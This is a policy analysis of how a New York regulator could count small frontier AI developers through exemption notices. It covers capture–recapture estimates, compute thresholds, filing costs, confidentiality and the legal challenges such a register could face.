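Two incomplete lists can give an estimate of how many names are missing from both. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If 60% of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably included about 60% of the lake's fish.

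Suppose nine small frontier developers have filed exemption notices with DIGIT. Cloud companies give the office a list of ten small frontier developers, and six of them are among the nine. The office has now seen

9 + 10 − 6 = 13 developers

Six of the ten on the compute list have filed, which suggests that coverage is 60%. If the nine filers are 60% of the population, the total is

9 × 10 ÷ 6 = 15

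and about two developers are on neither list.

The simple formula tends to give too high an answer when the lists are short, and it fails completely if they have no names in common, because it then divides by zero. The statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a version that adds one to each number and subtracts one at the end:

(9 + 1) × (10 + 1) ÷ (6 + 1) − 1 = 14.7

The standard error, a measure of how much the result would vary by chance, is the square root of

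(9 + 1) × (10 + 1) × (9 − 6) × (10 − 6) ÷ [(6 + 1)² × (6 + 2)] = 3.37

or about 1.8. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors on each side, from 11 to 18. The lower end is impossible, since the office has already seen 13 developers.

A single match has a large effect.

| Names on both lists | Developers seen | Simple estimate | Chapman's estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
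| 7 | 12 | 12.9 | 12.8 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 13 | 15 | 14.7 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 14 | 18 | 17.3 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 15 | 22.5 | 21 | 4.7 |

If a clerk fails to notice that a lab on the compute list filed under its parent's name, the number of matches falls from six to five and the simple estimate rises from 15 to 18. Including companies that don't belong on a list also inflates the estimate. If two of the four unmatched names on the compute list are labs that stayed below 10^26 operations, the list has only eight valid names and the estimate falls to 9 × 8 ÷ 6 = 12. The office should therefore check every name before using the formula.

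Both lists also have to describe the same population at the same time. If the notices date from March and the cloud records from December, a company that began its first frontier run in October might appear only in the cloud records. The formula would count it as a developer that should have filed in March but didn't.

Capture–recapture works much better with large numbers. With 900 filers, 1,000 names on the other list and 600 matches, the estimate is 1,500. Losing one match changes it by fewer than three, and the standard error is about 22, or 1.5% of the estimate, compared with 12% in the example with 15 developers. An EU authority counting thousands of exempt AI systems could use the method effectively even if DIGIT could not.

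### Developers that both lists tend to miss

The standard error covers only chance variation. Capture–recapture also assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a developer on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This is probably untrue of AI developers. A well-known lab with major investors is likely to have both lawyers who know about the notice and a large account with a major cloud company. A secretive lab using a small foreign supplier may be missing from both lists.

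Suppose there are really 20 small frontier developers. Ten are well known, and each has an 80% chance of being on the register and, separately, an 80% chance of being on the compute list. The other ten are obscure, and their chance is 20% for each list. On average the result is:

| | True number | On the register | On the compute list | On both | On neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known developers | 10 | 8 | 8 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
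| Obscure developers | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 6.4 |
| Total | 20 | 10 | 10 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

The simple estimate is 10 × 10 ÷ 6.8 = 14.7, well below the actual 20. The office would see about 13 names and think that one or two were missing, when about seven were.

The regulator could try to correct this by estimating the numbers of well-known and obscure developers separately. With the table's figures, this gives the correct total of 10 for each group, since 8 × 8 ÷ 6.4 = 10 and 2 × 2 ÷ 0.4 = 10. But the 0.4 is an average, and the actual number of obscure developers on both lists must be a whole number. In about two-thirds of cases it would be zero, and the simple formula could not estimate that group because it would divide by zero.

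A third list, such as developers that have published models, could help show which lists tend to include the same companies. But with three lists, each known developer could fall into any of seven combinations, such as being on the register and the compute list but having published no model. Thirteen developers would leave fewer than two per combination on average, too few to measure the relationships between the lists.

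The estimate can also be too high. A rich start-up that buys its own chips may be more likely than average to file a notice but less likely to appear in cloud records. If there are many companies like that, the lists overlap less than they would by chance, which inflates the estimate. A regulator could reduce this problem by combining records of owned and rented chips.

Secretive labs seem to be the bigger problem for exemption notices, because they have reasons to avoid being listed anywhere. So it would be safer to treat 15 developers as a rough minimum than as the middle of a range.

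### Looking for names instead

In the worked example, the more useful result is the list of four developers that appear in the cloud records but have not filed. DIGIT can write to them right away. If all four reply that they should have filed, the register grows from nine to 13, and the office can reach four more developers when it needs to warn labs about stolen model weights.

The estimate of 14.7 is 1.7 above the number of developers already seen, so one or two more might exist. But the standard error is 1.8, so the calculation can barely distinguish a complete list from an incomplete one. It also does not identify any missing developers, so the office would not know whom to warn. Finding one more company by asking another cloud supplier or following up a tip would help more than a more sophisticated formula.

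The calculation can still help the office decide whether to keep looking. If only two of the ten names on the compute list had filed, the simple estimate would be 45, which would be strong evidence that most developers were missing from the register. When nearly every name on a new list is already on the register, further searches of the same kind will probably find few new developers. The office should then try a different kind of source, such as university computing centres or foreign data centres.

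A published count of 13 confirmed small frontier developers and two possible ones still being checked would be clearer than an estimate of 14.7. Readers can compare the confirmed count from year to year if the office also reports how widely it searched.

### How the definition changes the count

The number of frontier developers can rise or fall even if companies' abilities stay the same, because the cost of reaching the fixed threshold of 10^26 operations changes. If a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations costs $120 million in 2026 and the cost of computing falls by 30% a year, the same run would cost $84 million in 2027, $59 million in 2028 and $41 million in 2029. A company with a training budget of $60 million could not become a frontier developer in 2026 but could in 2028.

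The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has also grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The law firm Orrick warned in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that more models could cross California's threshold over time and bring more developers under the law. If a register doubled in size by 2028, the reason might therefore be cheaper training rather than more companies reaching the frontier.

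New York's original text would have limited this growth. The version that Hochul signed in December 2025 required a model to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The hypothetical $120 million run would have qualified in 2026 but not in 2027. The original text also covered distilled models, which are trained on a frontier model or its output, if they had similar capabilities and cost more than $5 million, so it could have counted some cheap models that the final law does not cover. The final law kept only the computing-power test for models, so the total will keep growing as costs fall.

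The revenue threshold affects only how the total divides between large and small frontier developers. California's legislature raised it from $100 million to $500 million while considering SB 53, according to a California State Assembly analysis. That change moved a frontier developer with $300 million in revenue from the large group to the small one, but left the total number of frontier developers the same. Revenue growth moves developers from the small group to the large one. If three small developers cross $500 million in the same year that three new ones start training, an exemption register would list the same number of developers even though the total had grown by three.

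More efficient training can keep capable developers off the register. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a capability score. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scores 149.7, about the same as GPT-5 at 150.0 and slightly above Grok 4 at 147.1. Its training run used an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 operations, about a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4. The DeepSeek estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, but even ten times as many operations would fall just below the American threshold. A complete register of frontier developers in 2026 could therefore omit a lab whose model roughly matched the best models of mid-2025.

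Developers have strong reasons to keep improving efficiency. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big AI companies have spent heavily on better training methods, and that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models despite the scale of its training. Cheaper computing adds companies to the register whose models may no longer be exceptional. Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let other companies build strong models without crossing the threshold.

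A threshold that moves with the largest training run would keep the count steadier. Kumar and Manning calculated that about 14 to 16 new models would come within a factor of ten of the largest model to date in each year from 2025 to 2028. With Grok 4 as the largest, a threshold at one-tenth of its training compute would be 5 × 10^25 operations. OpenAI would be above it, since GPT-5 was trained with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25. If the largest run then grew fivefold in a year, the threshold would rise to 2.5 × 10^26, and Wexcombe's model, at 2 × 10^26, would no longer be counted.

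Such a rule would require the regulator to know the size of the largest training run, which the leading developers no longer reliably make public. The regulator could ask large developers for that figure in confidence and announce a new threshold once a year. It would need to set each threshold well in advance so that small labs planning a run would know whether they would have to file.

A fixed threshold that legislators occasionally raise is easier to follow but causes sudden breaks in the count. If California raised its threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations at the end of 2028, the median forecast for the number of models above it would fall from 81 to 27. The number of registered developers would also fall, though probably by a smaller proportion. The state could avoid the appearance of a collapse by publishing that year's count under both definitions, but only if notices in earlier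 years had asked for a range of computing power.

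## Costs, confidentiality and legal limits

A yearly notice would give a state better evidence for setting its thresholds, but filing it would cost small developers money and could expose their secrets. Some of them might challenge the requirement in court.

### The form and the legal work behind it

Filling in the form costs much less than working out a company's status. Suppose Wexcombe's lawyer spends 30 hours at $600 an hour deciding whether the company is a frontier developer and whether its group earns more than $500 million, and engineers spend 60 hours at $150 an hour adding up computing operations. That work costs $27,000. Filling in the form then takes one engineer an hour, which costs $150.

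The Treasury expected a similar range of costs when it began collecting ownership reports under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021. It estimated that a first report would cost about $85 for a company with a simple structure and about $2,615 for one with a complex structure, though both had to answer the same questions.

However, Wexcombe needs to do most of this work even if New York never asks for a notice. It has 72 hours to report an incident, so it needs to know beforehand that it is a frontier developer. It also needs to know its group's revenue to be sure that it doesn't have to register with the state. Its model cost about $200 million to train at the hypothetical price used earlier ($120 million for 1.2 × 10^26 operations), and $27,000 is just over 0.01% of that.

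The notice does add the risk of signing something untrue. In a private memorandum, a lawyer can write that the company's position is unclear. A form with two boxes doesn't allow that answer, so a careful lawyer will spend longer on it. DIGIT could add a third box for "not sure" and promise not to treat it as an admission. A lab that had fine-tuned another company's model could tick it and explain why in two sentences. DIGIT would then have the lab's name and learn which part of the definition confuses people.

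Cost is a better objection to a notice that starts at 10^25 operations. A lab that used 2 × 10^25 operations needs only a rough estimate to know that the American laws don't apply to it, and a new filing duty could force it to keep careful records for the first time. The form should accept a rough estimate from labs that far below the American laws' threshold.

### Who should pay

Under section 1428, as published by the New York State Senate, New York charges large frontier developers for the costs of "administering the obligations imposed by this article". Small developers pay nothing. If six large developers split a $10.4 million budget equally, each would pay about $1.7 million a year. The actual charge may be lower because the office has other work. The section doesn't specify how to calculate each developer's share.

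The notices would add little to Halvorsen's charge, though the company might resent paying to count its smaller rivals. If an official spent 20 hours checking each of 15 notices, at $100 an hour, the total would be $30,000, or $5,000 for each of the six companies sharing the budget. Halvorsen would also benefit if the notices helped DIGIT spot a company that had outgrown its exemption, because adding a seventh company would save each of the original six about $250,000 a year.

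A fee for small developers would raise very little. If 15 of them each paid $500, DIGIT would collect $7,500, less than 0.1% of its budget. If each paid $9,500, the amount California will charge data brokers for 2027, DIGIT would collect $142,500, or 1.4% of its budget.

If a company weighs the cost of filing against a possible $365,000 fine, a $9,500 fee raises the chance of detection needed to make filing worthwhile by only 2.6 percentage points. The fee would probably have more effect on companies that are unsure whether they need to file. Some would submit a free form to be safe, but few would pay $9,500 to report that they might be exempt. A fee would therefore prevent some unnecessary filings, but also exclude the doubtful cases that DIGIT most needs to hear about. Free filing with a charge for lateness seems better.

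### Whether the office could cope

The legislature gave DIGIT $10.4 million, about half the $21.2 million the governor recommended, according to the New York State Senate's *SFY 2026-27 Adopted Budget Report*. Finance.ua, covering the September announcement, reported that the money will pay for computer systems and a compliance team, but that the state had not said how many people the office would eventually employ.

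The office is also responsible for much more than frontier AI. EIN Presswire's *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium*, a release from the governor's office, describes DIGIT as a central body for digital safety that will regulate large frontier developers first. One could argue that it should therefore not spend time on companies the legislature chose to exempt.

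Receiving the notices would take little of that time. Six large developers will send 24 summaries of internal-use risks a year, and each will presumably take longer to read than a one-page notice. Looking for companies that haven't filed would take more work. If DIGIT spent eight hours on each of 40 possible developers, it would need 320 hours, or about eight weeks of one official's time.

Other bodies could do some of DIGIT's work. According to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), the attorney general's new unit will also investigate potential harms. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will help DIGIT review safety frameworks. If the centre takes over some of the technical review,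 DIGIT's staff will have more time to look for missing companies.

If DIGIT collects notices but never looks for missing companies, it should not publish the total as a count of developers. Skipping the search would save officials eight weeks of work, but readers would assume that someone had looked for the missing companies.

### A public or a confidential register

Publishing the register lets outsiders help the regulator find developers that haven't filed, for free. A journalist who knows that Wexcombe has trained a large model can check whether it is listed and, if it isn't, ask why. A rival that has filed and resents those that haven't can do the same. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and the Electronic Frontier Foundation could find hundreds of missing data brokers only because the states had published their registers.

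Employees can check a public list too. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that in September 2026 the New York attorney general's office drew attention to a portal where technology workers can report dangerous and possibly illegal AI development. An engineer who noticed that her employer was missing from the register could use that portal. If the register were confidential, she would have to take her manager's word that the company had filed.

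The main risk for a small developer is theft of its model weights, which a company of 40 people may guard less well than Google does. A public list would identify targets for thieves, and naming the compute supplier would give them a second possible target. A rival could also learn something from the size of the training run, especially if the company had not announced a model.

These risks depend on which details the office publishes. Publishing Wexcombe's name would reveal a great deal while the company uses its model in-house, but little that its customers don't already know once the model is released. New York already leaves contact details out of its list of large developers, and it could withhold more for small ones.

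| Item on the notice | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Company name and exemption claimed | Public once the company has released the model | Outsiders can spot missing names |
| Name of a company that has released nothing | Confidential, but included in the published total | The name could attract thieves |
| Range of operations and revenue | Public only as totals for several companies | Rivals could infer a company's plans |
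| Compute supplier and contact | Confidential | They could help an attacker |

Totals can still identify companies when a group has few members. If a table shows one exempt developer with no revenue and a run above 10^27 operations, people in the industry may guess which company it is. DIGIT could merge any group with fewer than three members into a neighbouring one.

Publishing filings makes the register more complete only if outsiders find more missing companies than publication deters from filing. Suppose 12 of 15 small developers would file confidentially, but only nine would file publicly. Outsiders would then have to lead the office to at least four of the six that didn't file for the public register to be more complete. Companies became less likely to file Form D after it went online, so DIGIT should expect publication to deter some filers.

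Confidentiality also depends on the agency's security. California used to require charities to send its attorney general a confidential form naming their major donors. In a lawsuit over the requirement, a court found that the state had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of these forms on its website. The safest protection is to keep anything that would be dangerous if leaked out of the filings, such as where a developer stores its model weights.

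Any strong promise of confidentiality would need to involve the legislature, because a new exemption from New York's Freedom of Information Law requires a statute, not just an agency regulation. The law already lets agencies withhold trade secrets and information whose release would cause substantial competitive injury, but each refusal may have to be defended in court.

### Fear of what comes next

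A small developer may expect that filing the first form will lead to heavier duties. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (November 2026) described a second bill that would require independent audits, give regulators more authority to examine model development and potentially limit AI companies' computing resources. Hochul has also said that the state could look into an AI "kill switch", according to Spangler.

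The legislature could impose those duties on Wexcombe without a register, because a law applies to every company that meets its definition. But the law would be easier to enforce against companies whose names were already on file, so an exempt developer that files does give up some protection, and no promise by this year's legislature would bind the next one. The notices could also help small developers. For instance, legislators might learn from them that a proposed audit duty would apply to companies with no sales.

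### Compelled speech and trade secrets

The US Constitution limits how far governments can force companies to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the owner of the social network X challenged a California law requiring large platforms to report twice a year on how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar content. In September 2024, the federal appeals court for the western states held that these reporting requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they would have made X state its opinions on controversial subjects. California agreed not to enforce them in a February 2025 settlement.

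An exemption notice should be much easier to defend in court if it asks only for facts, because courts are more willing to accept rules that make businesses disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information. A developer's report that its largest run used between 1.1 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 operations is factual, while a claim that its model poses little catastrophic risk is closer to an opinion. If DIGIT also asked how dangerous each exempt model was, the whole notice would be more vulnerable to a challenge.

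xAI brought a case closer to the subject in December 2025. California's training-data law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used. xAI argued that the law compelled speech, was too vague and took its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. That was an early ruling rather than a final decision, but an exemption notice would reveal much less than a summary of training data, and the state could keep the sensitive parts confidential.

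A confidential form can also be unconstitutional. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities report their major donors, because it could deter people from supporting unpopular causes and the state had not tailored it closely enough to its needs. The state had collected forms from tens of thousands of charities but rarely used them to start investigations. Information about computing power is less sensitive than the names of a cause's supporters, but a state that demands annual filings should still be able to show that it uses them. A form that asked Wexcombe to list all its investors would be harder to justify than one that asked only who controls the company.

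### Federal opposition

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul first signed the RAISE Act. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, the order directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". It also announces an AI Litigation Task Force to bring such challenges.

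The order can't cancel the RAISE Act by itself. A federal statute or a regulation authorised by Congress could override the Act, or a court could find it unconstitutional. The administration was still objecting in September 2026, when a White House official told Spangler that a "patchwork" of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation. New York has gone ahead anyway, and the National Law Review guide tells developers to prepare for 1 January.

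An exemption notice would give the administration a new example to use against the states, since it would place a duty on small companies that the law now mostly leaves alone. The example would be stronger if three states each required a different form. The shared form suggested earlier would weaken this argument as well as prevent double counting. It would not help if Congress barred states from regulating frontier models altogether, because the notice would probably be preempted along with the rest of the law.

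### The survey of cryptocurrency miners

Federal agencies face a further obstacle when they want to count an industry. In January 2024 the Energy Information Administration, the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy, set out to measure how much electricity cryptocurrency miners use. The White House budget office gave emergency approval for a compulsory survey, which let the agency skip the usual public comment period.

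Riot Platforms, a mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, sued in February. They relied on the Paperwork Reduction Act, which generally requires a federal agency to invite comments and obtain approval before it asks ten or more people or companies the same questions. The agency had estimated that the survey would take half an hour, but Riot said its staff had already spent more than 40 hours on it. A judge in Texas temporarily halted the survey almost immediately. In a settlement at the start of March, the agency agreed to destroy the answers and start over with public comment.

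The miners won because the agency had taken a shortcut, not because the government could never ask the questions. A federal AI agency could avoid the same outcome by allowing several months for comments and testing the form on a few labs before estimating how long it takes to complete. The act would apply even if there were only eight small frontier developers, because its regulations treat any reporting duty in a general rule as covering at least ten people. If the agency didn't get approval under the act, companies could ignore the form without penalty.

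The Paperwork Reduction Act does not bind New York. DIGIT would instead have to follow the state's rulemaking procedure, which also involves public comment and an analysis of the effects on small businesses.

### The Corporate Transparency Act

A government can also abandon a well-built register. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act to stop criminals from hiding behind anonymous companies. From January 2024, most small American companies had to tell FinCEN who owned or controlled them. The reports were confidential, though law enforcement agencies and some others could see them.

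The act exempted 23 kinds of organisation, including companies with a US office, more than 20 full-time employees and more than $5 million in revenue. Exempt organisations filed nothing, so a missing report was as hard for FinCEN to interpret as a missing name is for DIGIT.

FinCEN expected about 32 million companies to file reports in the first year, but fewer than half did. Most had until 1 January 2025, but on 3 December 2024 a federal judge in Texas blocked the act nationwide. Late that month, other judges lifted the block and then restored it within a few days, so companies had a reasonable excuse to wait. In March 2025 the Treasury announced that it would stop enforcing the act against domestic companies. FinCEN then exempted every company formed in the United States, so more than 99% of the companies it had expected to file no longer had to. In December 2025 a federal appeals court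 ruled the act constitutional, but the exemption stayed in place.

New York's LLC Transparency Act, in force since January 2026, shows how such a change can affect state law. The act requires an exempt limited liability company to file a signed statement of the exemption it relies on and renew it every year, which is a true exemption notice. But the act borrowed its definitions from the federal act, so when FinCEN exempted domestic companies, New York's register was limited to companies formed abroad. Domestic companies did not even have to file the exemption statement. Governor Hochul vetoed a bill in December 2025 that would have brought them back. An AI exemption notice should therefore use definitions written into the state's own law, as the RAISE Act's are.

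A notice for a dozen AI developers would provoke less opposition than a form for 32 million companies, many of them family businesses. But few people would defend it if a later governor wanted to drop it.

### Whether a count is worth having

Even a complete and lawful register might seem pointless if the companies on it had no duties. Filing a notice doesn't oblige Wexcombe to test its model or guard its weights. A legislator worried about small developers could require them to do both instead of counting them.

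A legislator who wants to extend large developers' duties to smaller ones has to decide where those duties should start. Suppose a bill would lower the revenue limit from $500 million to $100 million, and the duties cost developers $2 million a year each. If no frontier developer has revenue between the two limits, the change would have no effect. If 12 do, it would cost them $24 million a year in total and bring 12 more labs under a safety framework. The legislator can't tell which case is true from published estimates of training runs, because they seldom cover companies in that revenue range.

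A single survey could count exempt developers and cost less than a yearly notice. But it would be out of date within a year or two, and California has to review its definitions every year. It would be less useful after a theft of model weights, when DIGIT would need current contact details. A register would also let DIGIT remind small developers to report serious incidents, which should protect the public a little even if the state never adds another duty.

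The notice would cost little if the companies did not exist, because nobody would have to file. The legislature could still set the duty to expire after five years unless it voted to renew it. It should let the duty expire if reviewers had gone through five rounds of notices without using them to test a threshold and DIGIT had never needed to warn anyone on the list.
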